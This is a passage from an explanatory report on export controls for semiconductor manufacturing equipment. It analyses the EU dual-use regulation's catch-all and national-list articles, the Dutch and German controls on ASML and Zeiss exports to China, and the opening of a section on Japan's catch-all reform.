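It also produces only list entries, which control items by their specifications, regardless of the buyer. A scanner that uses 193 nm light and has an overlay of 1.6 nm falls outside the new lithography entry. One at 1.4 nm that can print the features the entry specifies needs a licence even for a plant that makes chips for cars. The pump remains uncontrolled, because nobody would list ordinary pumps just to restrict sales to a few dozen factories. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the regulation's lists and general licences, but not the articles that contain the catch-all controls. To control the pump because of the factory that ordered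 it, the EU would have to rely on those articles as they stand or pass new legislation.

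## How the EU catch-all works and whether it reaches China

Article 4 of the European Union regulation contains the general catch-all control, Article 5 adds one for surveillance technology, and Article 8 deals with repairs and other technical help. Suppose the firm with the corrosion-resistant pump is German and the buyer is an advanced-node fab in China. Article 4 can require a licence only if the pump is for one of three uses, all involving weapons or other military goods.

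### The uses that Article 4 covers

One use covered by Article 4 is chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with missiles that can deliver them. An item qualifies if it is for use "in connection with" almost any stage in the life of such a weapon, from development to storage. This part of the article applies to exports to any country outside the EU, including China.

Article 4 also covers a "military end-use", but only if the purchasing country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The regulation gives the phrase three meanings:

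- building the item into something on a member state's military list;
- using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, produce or maintain something on that list;
- using unfinished products in a plant that makes something on that list.

Each meaning of military end use depends on a listed military product, so a military customer alone doesn't meet the definition. If an army ordered the pump for a barracks' water supply, the pump would have no military end use, even with an embargo in force.

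A commercial chip factory fits this definition as poorly as it fits the one Wassenaar suggests. The government would have to show that the factory also makes chips designed for weapons. Those chips needn't be most of its output, because Article 4 covers items intended "in part" for a use of concern.

The remaining use is as parts for military items exported from an EU country without a licence or in breach of one. It requires no embargo. A gearbox for an illegally exported armoured vehicle would qualify, but spare parts for a smuggled lithography machine would not, because the machine is a dual-use item and is not on a military list.

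### How the licence requirement arises

Under the inform trigger, the government only has to tell the exporter that the items "may be" intended for one of these uses, so it can act on intelligence that falls short of proof.

An exporter that learns of such a use on its own only has to notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Article 4 sets no deadline for this decision, and the authority can decide that no licence is needed even if the order comes from a missile factory. The official summary of the regulation, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, leaves out this step and says that unlisted items need a licence if they are intended for these uses.

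Once the authority requires a licence, it has wide discretion over whether to grant one. Under Article 15, it must consider international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. A government worried about Chinese AI could easily refuse a licence for the pump on those grounds, but it can make that decision only if one of the Article 4 uses applies.

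BAFA, the German licensing authority, interprets awareness strictly. Its leaflet *Die neue EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung* (2021) requires positive knowledge, which it equates with direct intent in criminal law. An exporter has no duty to notify if it merely thinks a weapons use is possible or carelessly fails to find out. But it counts as aware if it knows of sources that would give it the answer without special effort. The leaflet is not legally binding and warns that courts may disagree with it. The US threshold looks lower, since US rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

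### States that act on suspicion

Article 4(3) lets a member state require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the same uses. The exporter must then apply for one instead of notifying the authority and waiting for its decision. According to a Commission information note of May 2026, 16 of the 27 member states have adopted such a rule. Article 5(3) gives member states the same option for surveillance technology, and ten have taken it.

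| Where suspicion is enough to require a licence | Member states |
|---|---|
| Weapons uses and surveillance technology | Belgium (in part), Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Weapons uses only | Austria, Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg |
| Neither | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

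Belgium counts only in part because the note lists rules only for the Flemish and Walloon regions. Most of the 16 copied the regulation's wording closely. Bulgaria's provision, as the note quotes it, requires a licence where the conditions of Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met and doesn't mention suspicion.

The Netherlands and Germany, home to ASML and Zeiss, are among the 11. In written answers to Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, the Dutch foreign ministry nevertheless said that exporters must notify the authorities if they have "indications" that unlisted goods could be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. That standard is close to a suspicion test and lower than awareness, though an answer to a journalist doesn't change the law.

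The count matters only a little for chip exports, because Article 4(3) changes how much the exporter has to know but doesn't change the three uses. An Austrian firm that strongly suspects its pump will help to make AI processors still needs no licence, because making them isn't one of those uses.

### National decisions in a single market

The Commission can amend the regulation's annexes, but it can't send an exporter an inform notice. The exporter's home country decides on licences and sets the penalties. The Dutch government therefore decides on ASML's exports, and BAFA decides on anything Zeiss ships directly to China. When Zeiss delivers optics to ASML's Dutch factory, nothing leaves the EU, so Article 4 does not apply.

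When a government requires a licence under Article 4, it must immediately tell its own customs service. It must also send the other member states and the Commission the relevant details, especially the items and the end users. It can withhold these details if it considers sharing them inappropriate because of the nature of the transaction or the sensitivity of the information. The other governments must give what they receive "due consideration" and pass it to their customs services, but they don't have to impose the same requirement.

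The duties are somewhat stronger after a refusal. Suppose the Dutch government has refused a licence for a pump, and a German firm applies to sell nearly the same pump to the same Chinese factory. BAFA must check for earlier refusals and consult the Dutch government, which has 10 working days to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical. The two governments can extend that period. If the Dutch government does not reply in time, the regulation treats it as having said they are not essentially identical. BAFA can approve the sale even if the Dutch government says they are, but it must then explain its decision to the other governments and the Commission.

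This procedure has a large gap for unlisted goods, because an authority looks for earlier refusals only when it has a licence decision to make. A German firm that has had no notice from BAFA and isn't aware of a weapons use never applies for a licence, so it can ship the pump that the Dutch government stopped. To prevent this backfilling, BAFA would have to act on the Dutch information and send the German firm a notice.

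A government can also ask another member state to refuse or withdraw a licence that might harm its essential security interests. The two must then consult, but the result isn't binding.

Giving the Commission more power would make controls more uniform, but the Dutch government has been cautious about this. GroenLinks-PvdA members of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer) questioned the cabinet about its response to the Commission's 2024 white paper. They noted that the cabinet supported the aim of coordinated EU controls but seemed reluctant to expand the Commission's powers.

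### Whether China is under an arms embargo

In June 1989, after the Chinese army suppressed the protests in Beijing, the European Council, which consists of heads of state or government, issued a declaration in Madrid. The declaration called on member states to end military cooperation with China and impose "an embargo on trade in arms". The EU Sanctions Map still quotes it in its entry for China.

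Article 2(19) of the dual-use regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council.

On a plain reading, the Madrid declaration does not qualify. It is a political declaration by the European Council, whereas the definition refers to the Council, in which national ministers adopt legal acts. It also predates the European Union, as noted in *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989 (English Text)* from the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China.

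Grimmett told the US Senate in *Testimony of Richard F. Grimmett* that the declaration neither defined military cooperation nor listed the arms it covered. Later embargoes were more formal, and he contrasted the declaration with the one on Burma, which the EU had set out in a binding common position.

The Dutch foreign ministry reached the same conclusion in November 2025, when Nieuwsuur asked whether exporters must report military uses in China. The ministry answered that the embargo is only a political declaration and does not meet the regulation's definition. Exporters to China therefore have no duty to report a military end use, although the ministry said many do so anyway. At one point the ministry wrote that Article 4(1) did not apply at all. That can't be right, because the duty to report uses in weapons of mass destruction depends on the same paragraph, so the ministry presumably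 meant only the part about military end use.

The declaration still has practical effects. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it doesn't license exports to China of weapons designed to kill, or of parts for them, though it may approve other military goods case by case. In October 2020 the Dutch government extended the embargo to Hong Kong, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Stricter arms export policy for Hong Kong* (2020). So the CECC overstates the case in concluding that no European government can effectively use the embargo to prevent arms sales to China. The Dutch ministry also considers the embargo when it decides on licences for dual-use goods, so the declaration can help justify refusing a licence, though in the Dutch view it can't create a licence requirement.

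European governments have long disagreed about what the declaration requires for weapons. SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China* singles out France and the United Kingdom, then a member state, for taking different approaches. It is harder to establish whether governments also disagree about the dual-use regulation. BAFA's leaflet notes that the definition of an arms embargo is unchanged from the 2009 regulation, but it doesn't discuss whether that definition covers China. The Dutch answer is explicit, but it doesn't bind BAFA or any other country's authority.

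The Council's Common Position 2008/944 sets binding rules for arms exports in general, but it does not itself impose an embargo on China, which is what Article 2(19) requires. A lawyer could still argue that it makes the 1989 embargo binding, because the Dutch government refuses to license lethal weapons for China under the first criterion of those rules, which concerns international obligations. The Dutch reading of Article 2(19) is much more natural.

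On the Dutch government's reading of the law, a company can knowingly sell unlisted parts to a Chinese military customer without reporting it, unless it also knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction or to illegally exported arms. This matters for chipmaking equipment. In December 2025 Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reported on Nieuwsuur's investigation of ASML's sales to a Chinese military research institute. ASML replied that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts that needed no licence. It added that suppliers can't judge for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker should face export controls, and that governments are responsible for national security. Bits&Chips' opinion piece *ASML deserved better* criticised the investigation as thin.

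The Council could close this gap by adopting a binding embargo on China, but the decision would have to be unanimous. France and Germany strongly supported lifting the existing embargo around 2005, while the United States strongly opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *European Union's Arms Control Regime and Arms Exports to China*.

Even a binding embargo would do little to restrict exports to advanced-node fabs, because it would not broaden the narrow definition of military end use. It would have more effect on exports to an institute that develops weapons.

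### Stretching the clause on weapons of mass destruction

The clause on weapons of mass destruction applies even without an embargo, so a European government could try the argument the United States used to restrict work by US persons. Article 4 covers an item if it "may be" intended, even in part, for use "in connection with" developing nuclear weapons, and weapons designers use powerful computers. The government would argue that the pump helps to make processors for a supercomputer, which may help to design a warhead.

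Every added step weakens the argument. Article 4 concerns what "the items in question" are for, and this pump is for making chips that the factory will sell to many customers. In interpreting similar wording in Article 5, BAFA looks at the specific purpose in the individual case and dismisses a purely abstract risk of misuse. If the same approach holds for Article 4, a general judgement that advanced chips help China's weapons programmes would not be enough. A government with intelligence that a particular factory supplies a nuclear weapons laboratory would have a far better case, even if most of the factory's customers were civilian.

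Such a government would probably have to proceed factory by factory. Article 4 doesn't say how an authority must inform exporters, so it doesn't expressly rule out a public notice to all of them, like the one the United States issued in October 2022. But a notice covering every item for every advanced-node fab in China would be hard to present as information about particular items. An exporter that lost sales because of the notice would have good reason to challenge it in court.

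### Repairs and maintenance

Article 8 covers "technical assistance", which includes repairs, maintenance, testing, training and advice, whether in person or by telephone. Its basic rule is narrower than Article 4's because the assistance must relate to an item that is both listed in Annex I and for one of the weapons-related uses in Article 4. The inform trigger and the duty to notify work as they do for exports.

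Annex I has included some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines since November 2025, so repairing one now involves a listed item. Article 8 still does not require a licence for an engineer to repair one in an ordinary commercial fab, because the repair has no link to weapons.

Article 8 also exempts the minimum work necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that a government has licensed for export. If the Dutch government licensed a scanner for export in 2024, it can't use the basic rule to stop routine maintenance two years later, even if it would no longer approve the sale.

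Member states may extend the inform trigger to work on unlisted items and may add a suspicion test, but both options still require a link to weapons.

The article also covers only some people. It applies to anyone who provides help from the EU, and to people and companies resident or established in the EU who provide it abroad. A Dutch engineer who flies to Shanghai to repair a scanner is therefore covered. A local engineer employed by ASML's Chinese subsidiary probably isn't, unless colleagues in the Netherlands guide the repair.

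Spare parts and software updates come under different rules because sending them abroad counts as an export, even if the software is sent electronically. They need a licence if they are on a control list or if Article 4 applies.

### A catch-all control without a weapons link

The EU already has one end-use control unrelated to weapons. Article 5, added in 2021, covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by extracting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Article 5 has the same triggers as Article 4, but the uses of concern are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. It applies to exports anywhere outside the EU, and the destination need not be under an arms embargo.

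The EU did not need a multilateral regime to agree on this first. The regulation's preamble says that the EU should be able to react quickly to new risks from emerging technologies and should then seek equivalent controls multilaterally. This is strong evidence that EU law can include an end-use control on unlisted items that requires neither a weapons link nor Russia's consent. In principle, lawmakers could write a similar article for advanced chip production.

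The comparison has limits. Article 5 applies only to products specially designed for surveillance, so it does not affect exporters of ordinary computers. A chip rule with the same restriction might cover parts specially designed for advanced etching machines, but not the pump. The uses also differ, because repression and serious human rights violations are wrongs in themselves, while making advanced chips is normally a lawful business that EU governments subsidise at home.

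Under Article 5, national decisions can also lead to a public warning. Governments review each other's licence requirements, normally within 30 working days. If all of them agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. According to BAFA's leaflet, all 27 governments must agree expressly, so one can prevent publication by not responding. The leaflet advises exporters of a published item to check its intended use especially carefully, but publication alone does not create a licence requirement.

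Little public evidence shows how often governments use Article 5. Of the member states best known for large export industries, Italy has adopted the optional suspicion test, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. Information about Article 4 is scarce too. The Dutch ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in the five years to October 2025, a figure that includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It would not say how often it had required a licence for unlisted goods, because it considers that information commercially confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether the Dutch government has already used the inform trigger to stop individual shipments to Chinese chip factories.

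The regulation's preamble gives a reason for some of this secrecy, which is that publishing licensing data could help suppliers outside the EU undercut a member state's refusals.

The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation to add a chip production article. The Council could act by qualified majority, so no single government could veto the change, whereas any one government can veto an arms embargo. The process would probably be slow. BAFA describes several years of negotiations before lawmakers agreed on the current text in November 2020, and the regulation did not take effect until September 2021.

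A government that doesn't want to wait can act alone under Articles 9 and 10, which allow national controls for reasons of public security. Article 4 also preserves a government's right to restrict exports on similar grounds under Regulation 2015/479, the EU's general law on exports.

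## How the Netherlands and Germany use national lists

The Dutch and German governments used Article 9 of the EU regulation to control technology that Annex I left out. Article 4 would have required either a link to weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo, and on the Dutch reading, China is not under such an embargo. Article 9 allows national controls without meeting either condition.

### Articles 9 and 10

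Under Article 9 of the European Union regulation, a member state can ban exports of dual-use items not listed in Annex I, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other member states and give its reasons, but it doesn't need their agreement. Public security is a broad ground, so a government can act on a general judgement that a technology is dangerous, without evidence about any particular buyer.

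A national list binds only exporters in the country that wrote it, so companies in neighbouring countries may make the sales it blocks. Article 10 partly addresses this. Suppose the Netherlands has listed a type of deposition tool and a German company makes a similar one. Germany can require a licence for the German tool without changing its own list if the Commission has published the Dutch list and BAFA has told the company that its tool may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns.

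Article 10 therefore combines a list with an inform trigger. It has no knowledge trigger, so a German company that knows what its customer makes can still ship until BAFA contacts it. Article 10 covers a wider range of uses than Article 4, because they need not involve weapons. But the item must be on a member state's list, and the corrosion-resistant pump is not on any of these lists.

According to the University of Liège (2023), governments could not use Article 10 until the Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023. The Commission published another in July 2026. The lists apply to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

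The Dutch government did not expect much help from Article 10. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher noted that no government had yet used the provision. She added that many member states had no direct reason to copy a Dutch control, because only a few countries have advanced chipmaking equipment to export.

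### The EUV decision of 2019

The Netherlands did not use a national list the first time it blocked the export of an important chip tool. EUV machines already needed an export licence, so in 2019 the government stopped ASML from shipping one to a Chinese customer by not renewing its licence.

The evidence for American involvement comes mainly from the press and politicians. In January 2020, VATupdate's *EU export licenses* (2020) cited a press report that the Dutch government had stopped the export of chipmaking machines to China after US pressure. It also cited a column by the political theorist Luuk van Middelaar, who called the case a warning and called for common EU export licences as the best protection for Dutch commercial interests. Four years later, Laurens Dassen, an opposition member of parliament, asked the trade minister, Reinette Klever, about the claim of US pressure. She declined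 to discuss talks with foreign partners, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024).

Whatever the motive, the decision was easy to carry out because the government did not have to write a rule or prove what the customer would make. It could not block sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines in the same way, because the company could sell them to China without a Dutch licence until September 2023.

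### The 2023 regulation

Schreinemacher's letter announced that the government would propose new controls at Wassenaar. She thought consensus there was unlikely because Russia could block it, so the Netherlands would write a national list in the meantime. She also cited talks with international partners, which had produced the understanding with the United States and Japan two months earlier.

The government published the list on 30 June 2023 in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the official gazette's text of the regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment. Since 1 September 2023, nobody may export the following from the Netherlands without a licence, where Annex I does not already control them:

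- the better immersion DUV lithography machines;
- three kinds of equipment for depositing or growing thin layers on a wafer, including one for the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches;
- EUV pellicles, which are thin membranes that protect the blueprint in a lithography machine, and the equipment that makes them;
- specially designed parts and accessories for this equipment, along with its software and technology.

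The lithography entry shows how precise a list can be. It covers 193 nm machines whose smallest feature is 45 nm or less, calculated using the Rayleigh formula with k fixed at 0.25. To be covered, a machine needs a numerical aperture of at least 193 × 0.25 ÷ 45, or about 1.07. Dry machines, which have no water between the lens and the wafer, can't have an aperture above 1, so the entry excludes them all. The best immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a calculated smallest feature of about 36 nm.

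A second test, an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, separates newer immersion machines from older ones.

In the explanatory memorandum, Schreinemacher argued that uncontrolled export of the listed equipment is a risk to public security because the equipment makes chips with an advanced architecture. She wrote that such chips can contribute crucially to some advanced military applications and can be used to develop sophisticated weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. She added that uncontrolled export could have other significant long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not specify them.

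This is close to the American argument of October 2022 and has the same weakness, since it uses what chips can do to justify controlling machines that mostly make chips for civilian customers. But Article 9 requires less justification than Article 4 would. The minister had to justify controlling a class of equipment on grounds of public security, but didn't have to show that a particular scanner was going to help build a particular weapon.

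The list determines which exports need a licence, but the government still considers end use when it decides whether to grant one. According to the memorandum, officials need to be able to check in advance who the end user is and what they will do with the equipment. Applicants must name the recipient and end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use.

The minister expected 24 applications at first and then about 20 a year. These numbers are small partly because one licence can cover several shipments. By February 2024 the government had granted "a few" licences for China, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024). The government was answering a question about a report in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that it had also withdrawn licences from ASML. The minister at the time, Geoffrey van Leeuwen,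 would not comment on individual licences, but the regulation allows withdrawal for reasons of foreign or security policy.

### Older machines in September 2024

The overlay threshold excluded the next model down, the NXT:1980i, so Chinese chipmakers ordered many more of those machines. On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended the list to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

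The stated reason was that these machines can also be relevant to making advanced chips with military uses. *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024) made the change and took effect the day after publication. Klever expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

Bits&Chips' *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* identifies the machines as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i and notes that until then only Washington had restricted them. The United States gives up its special claim over such machines if the country of first export has put them on a control list. By listing the machines, the Netherlands restricted exports that had needed no Dutch licence. It also regained the decision on sales that Washington had been controlling, which a catch-all control would not have achieved.

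The same amendment lowered a temperature threshold in one of the deposition entries, from 45 °C in the 2023 version to 30 °C in the 2024 version. The entry covered equipment for certain transistor metals only if it had a source vessel designed for temperatures above the threshold. A tool with a vessel designed for 40 °C thus came under control a year after a nearly identical one designed for 50 °C. The Dutch government described such changes as technical, and there is no documentary evidence that anyone had designed a tool to avoid the entry. Still, the change shows why officials have to keep revising a list that relies on specifications.

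### More tools in April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands extended the list well beyond lithography. The additions appear in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025):

- seven more kinds of deposition equipment and two kinds of cleaning equipment;
- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers;
- some systems that measure the alignment of layers to within 0.5 nm;
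- software that optimises the patterns on masks, as the blueprints are called, for DUV machines;
- equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1 percent.

The last entry is the most relevant to servicing because it covers machines that ASML has already delivered. An upgrade that lets a scanner process 202 wafers an hour instead of 200 now needs a licence. Speed is especially important to chipmakers that use multi-patterning, because they put each wafer through the scanner several times.

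Klever again cited military uses of advanced chips and described the changes as an update based on the latest technological insights. The Government of the Netherlands also noted in *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) that buyers can combine Dutch tools with foreign ones to produce advanced chips. This is a reason to control a measuring instrument even though it can't make a chip by itself. The same reasoning could apply to the pump, which an advanced factory also combines with other equipment, but the government has limited its controls to technically specialised products.

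### What moved to the EU list

In November 2025 the EU took over part of the Dutch list. The Commission had added the first group of Dutch chip tools to Annex I, and the Netherlands then removed them from its own regulation (Staatscourant, *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen*, 2025).

| Items | Dutch control began | Control list since 15 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less | September 2023 | Annex I |
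| EUV pellicles and the first three kinds of deposition or growth equipment | September 2023 | Annex I |
| Immersion machines with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | September 2024 | Dutch list |
| Further deposition equipment, and cleaning equipment | April 2025 | Dutch list |
| Inspection and alignment measurement systems | April 2025 | Dutch list |
| Mask optimisation software and output upgrades | April 2025 | Dutch list |

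The Netherlands had a second national list from December 2024, for emerging technologies such as quantum computers and some metal 3D printers. It withdrew that list in November 2025 because Annex I by then covered everything on it.

A national list can become a European control within about two years. National controls on the older immersion machines did not become European controls, even though these machines can make 7 nm chips. The EU's November 2026 update probably overlaps with some of the remaining Dutch entries on deposition and cleaning.

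### Country neutrality

All these Dutch measures apply to every destination outside the EU, so ASML needs a licence to sell a listed scanner to TSMC in Taiwan, just as it does to sell one to SMIC in Shanghai. The Dutch government calls this principle country neutrality, a term it has used since it announced the first regulation in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

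The neutrality applies only to the licence requirement. When officials decide on an application, they consider the destination country along with the product, the end user and the risk of misuse, so they can approve a sale to Taiwan and refuse the same sale to China. A general licence also allows exports of Annex I items to a few close partners, including Japan and the United States, without a review of each transaction.

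Few people doubt that the government has China in mind. The Dutch IT publication Computable wrote that the measure was in practice meant mainly for exports to China and that it followed American policy. Van Leeuwen told parliament that the control was not aimed at China specifically, but in the same set of answers he cited Dutch military intelligence on China's interest in Dutch lithography knowledge.

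In June 2026 the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said it follows from the EU regulation that export control is country-neutral, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that a control is not a ban (Tweede Kamer, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026).

The claim about individual review is well founded, but the claim about neutrality is too strong. Country neutrality looks more like a policy the government values than a legal requirement. The regulation treats countries under an arms embargo differently from others, and Article 9 allows outright bans. National lists can also limit an entry to particular destinations, so the official compilation needs a rule for entries that don't.

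A control on all destinations lets the government tell Beijing that it treats all buyers alike, and makes it harder for a buyer to route a machine through a third country. It also makes American-style rules difficult to copy, since section 744.23 names a group of countries and presumes denial for Chinese-owned factories. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask for the same approach, and Sjoerdsma said in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

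### Licences for a single export

The Netherlands can also require a licence for a single export of an unlisted item. Dutch officials call this an ad hoc licensing requirement or a catch-all decision. It is how the Netherlands applies the inform trigger in Articles 4 and 5 of the EU regulation.

*Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the Dutch foreign ministry's annual report on export controls, explains the power. To use it, the government needs information that the buyer intends one of the uses covered by those articles. The decision applies to a specific product and destination. The government may still grant a licence, for instance if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can also impose the licence requirement on goods that only pass through the Netherlands, if the concern is weapons of mass destruction or military use in an embargoed country.

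According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Do I need a licence to export dual-use goods*, indications that someone might use the goods to develop weapons of mass destruction can be enough to require a licence.

There is no known public record of a catch-all decision for chipmaking equipment, though the ministry won't say how often it makes such decisions. The government's choice to amend its list in 2024 despite Chinese protests suggests that it did not consider the catch-all power sufficient. It would have had less reason to amend the list if it could have stopped exports of immersion scanners through individual letters to exporters.

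### Servicing and spare parts

Dutch law controls part of the servicing of chip machines by requiring licences to export the goods and information that servicing requires. The clearest official statement of this is in Klever's answers to Dassen in October 2024. She wrote that the licence requirement has covered exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed equipment since September 2023, and for the older immersion machines since September 2024.

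The Dutch list also covers technology necessary for the use of listed equipment. It adopts the definitions in Annex I, under which use includes installation, maintenance and repair. A confidential repair procedure can therefore need a licence even if ASML sends it by email.

Three kinds of servicing seem to fall outside the control:

- **Ordinary parts.** A standard valve or pump that fits many machines is not specially designed for a scanner. It needs no licence, even if the scanner stops without it.
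- **Work alone.** The regulation prohibits unlicensed exports. An engineer who travels to China and repairs a machine with parts that are already there may export nothing, unless the engineer takes or sends listed technology. Since April 2025 the regulation has also rested on the Dutch law on strategic services, but Klever described this as a matter of legal tidiness and did not announce a control on repair work as such.
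- **Parts from elsewhere.** The Dutch requirement applies to exports from the Netherlands, so it does not cover a part that a supplier ships to China from another country.

How strictly the government uses these licences is much less clear. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported on new Dutch limits on ASML's business in China. Dassen asked whether the government planned to stop renewing licences for spare parts for machines that Chinese companies had already bought. Klever neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that a licence requirement does not mean the government no longer grants licences, and that officials assess each application separately. Press reports from 2025 indicate the Netherlands was still allowing servicing.

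Official documents therefore show that the government can stop the supply of specialised parts, software and technical information for the immersion machines that matter most, but not how often it has done so. According to the annual report, neither of the two national regulations carries the reporting duty that applies under the EU regulation, which makes the practice harder to follow from outside. The Netherlands already has most of the legal power it would need over parts and software, so the important uncertainty for American officials who want Chinese fabs to lose their maintenance is how the Dutch government decides on licence applications.

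### Germany

Germany has also used Article 9, but with less direct effect on Chinese chip factories. In July 2024 it added emerging technologies, including quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, to the national section of its export list. The 2025 update of Annex I now covers many of the same technologies.

The more contentious issue in 2024 was Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics for ASML's machines. Bloomberg reported that the United States wanted Germany to stop the company from shipping components to China. A ban would affect machines already installed there, since no other company supplies replacements for damaged lenses or mirrors.

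German officials held that limits on exports to a particular country belong in sanctions. The EU has used sanctions this way against Russia, but they require a unanimous decision by the member states, so any one government could block restrictions on China. The German position also doesn't fully address the American request, because Germany could have listed the optics for every destination, as the Dutch did with scanners, and then refused licences for China.

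Germany could have acted even faster under Article 10. The Dutch regulation covers specially designed parts for the scanners on its list, and optics made for one of those scanners would normally count. Once the Commission had published the Dutch list, BAFA could have informed Zeiss that parts bound for an advanced Chinese fab might serve a use that raises public security concerns. Zeiss would then have needed a licence, without a new German list entry or proof of a weapons programme. BAFA can still do this for optics for the older immersion machines. The licence requirement would apply only to Zeiss, which is enough if nobody else makes the parts.

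No public record shows that Germany has done this. European law gave German officials a way to control the parts, though they could still have reasonable policy objections to singling out China.

### Why both governments published lists

The most obvious reason to prefer a list is that companies can tell whether it applies to them. Schreinemacher wrote in March 2023 that firms must know exactly where they stand and have time to adapt. A Dutch exporter that is unsure can send customs the technical data and ask for a classification. Under an end-use control, it would have to find out whether a Chinese customer's production line exceeds a threshold, and the customer has a strong incentive to be vague.

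A list also treats competitors in the same country equally, whereas a catch-all decision binds only the company that receives it. This difference matters less for ASML, which has no real rival in advanced lithography, than for makers of deposition equipment. It matters a great deal for pumps and valves, which many firms sell.

The risk of lawsuits may also explain the choice of a list. A company that loses a sale because of Article 4 can argue that its machine was for commercial chips, and the government may have to reveal intelligence to prove otherwise. A company that challenges a list has a harder case, because the government can cite the broad public security ground in Article 9, a published explanation and a precise description of the equipment. A court would probably examine whether the requirement is proportionate, and the Dutch minister said in 2023 and again in January 2025 that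 it was, given the security risks and the country's exceptional position in the chip industry. Neither government has said publicly that it chose a list to avoid litigation, so this explanation is an inference from the law.

These reasons are strongest for scanners and other specialised machines, which a handful of companies make in a few models. They are much weaker for ordinary pumps, gases and valves, where only an end-use control could pick out the few sales that matter.

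Article 9 may allow such a control. It refers to national measures in general and treats a control list as one form of measure. On that reading, a Dutch minister could require a licence for any dual-use item that an exporter knows an advanced-node fab will use. The control would still be country-neutral because it would apply wherever the fab is. But the minister would have to defend a much broader measure as proportionate, and exporters would lose the certainty that the government promised them. Other member states could not use Article 10 to apply the same control, because that article covers only items on published lists.

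## How Japan's catch-all works after the October 2025 reform

The Dutch and German governments used national control lists and did not change the EU catch-all. Japan has had chipmaking equipment on its own control list since July 2023, and on 9 October 2025 it widened its catch-all control for conventional weapons. A Japanese company that sells certain unlisted goods to China must now check whether the buyer makes weapons or will use the goods to make them, even if the government has never warned it about that buyer. The new duty does not cover chipmaking equipment.

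### The Act and the 16 rows

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 governs Japanese exports of goods (Article 48) and technology (Article 25). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues the licences. Article 48, reprinted in METI's *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令案 参照条文*, requires a licence to export specified kinds of goods to specified regions where the cabinet considers that the exports would hinder international peace and security. This requirement doesn't mention weapons.

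Cabinet orders name the goods and technologies that need a licence, and METI's ministerial ordinances set the detailed specifications. The main cabinet order for goods, the Export Trade Control Order, has a table of 16 rows. Rows 1 to 15 are the list-based controls, according to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025). Row 1 contains weapons, and most of the other rows follow the lists of the multilateral regimes. Chipmaking equipment is in row 7, which covers electronics. Anything that meets the specifications in rows 1 to 15 needs a licence for every destination.

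Row 16, the catch-all, covers whole chapters of the customs tariff, including all machinery, but leaves out goods such as food and timber. It includes the corrosion-resistant pump and an etching machine that falls short of the specifications in row 7.

Exporters can still ship almost everything in row 16 from Japan without a licence. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), an industry body, explains in *補完的輸出規制の見直しに関する政省令等の改正に係るパブリックコメントの内容について* (2025) that Article 1 of the order requires a licence for row 16 goods, but Article 4 lifts the requirement unless one of three conditions holds. The first two conditions, on end use and end user, are Japan's version of the knowledge trigger. The third, a notice from METI, is its inform trigger.

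### The old system and its problems

Japan introduced its catch-all for weapons of mass destruction in April 2002 and its catch-all for conventional weapons in November 2008, according to *Japan's Catch-All Export Control Amendments, Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026). Hamamoto works for TIMEWELL, which sells export compliance software.

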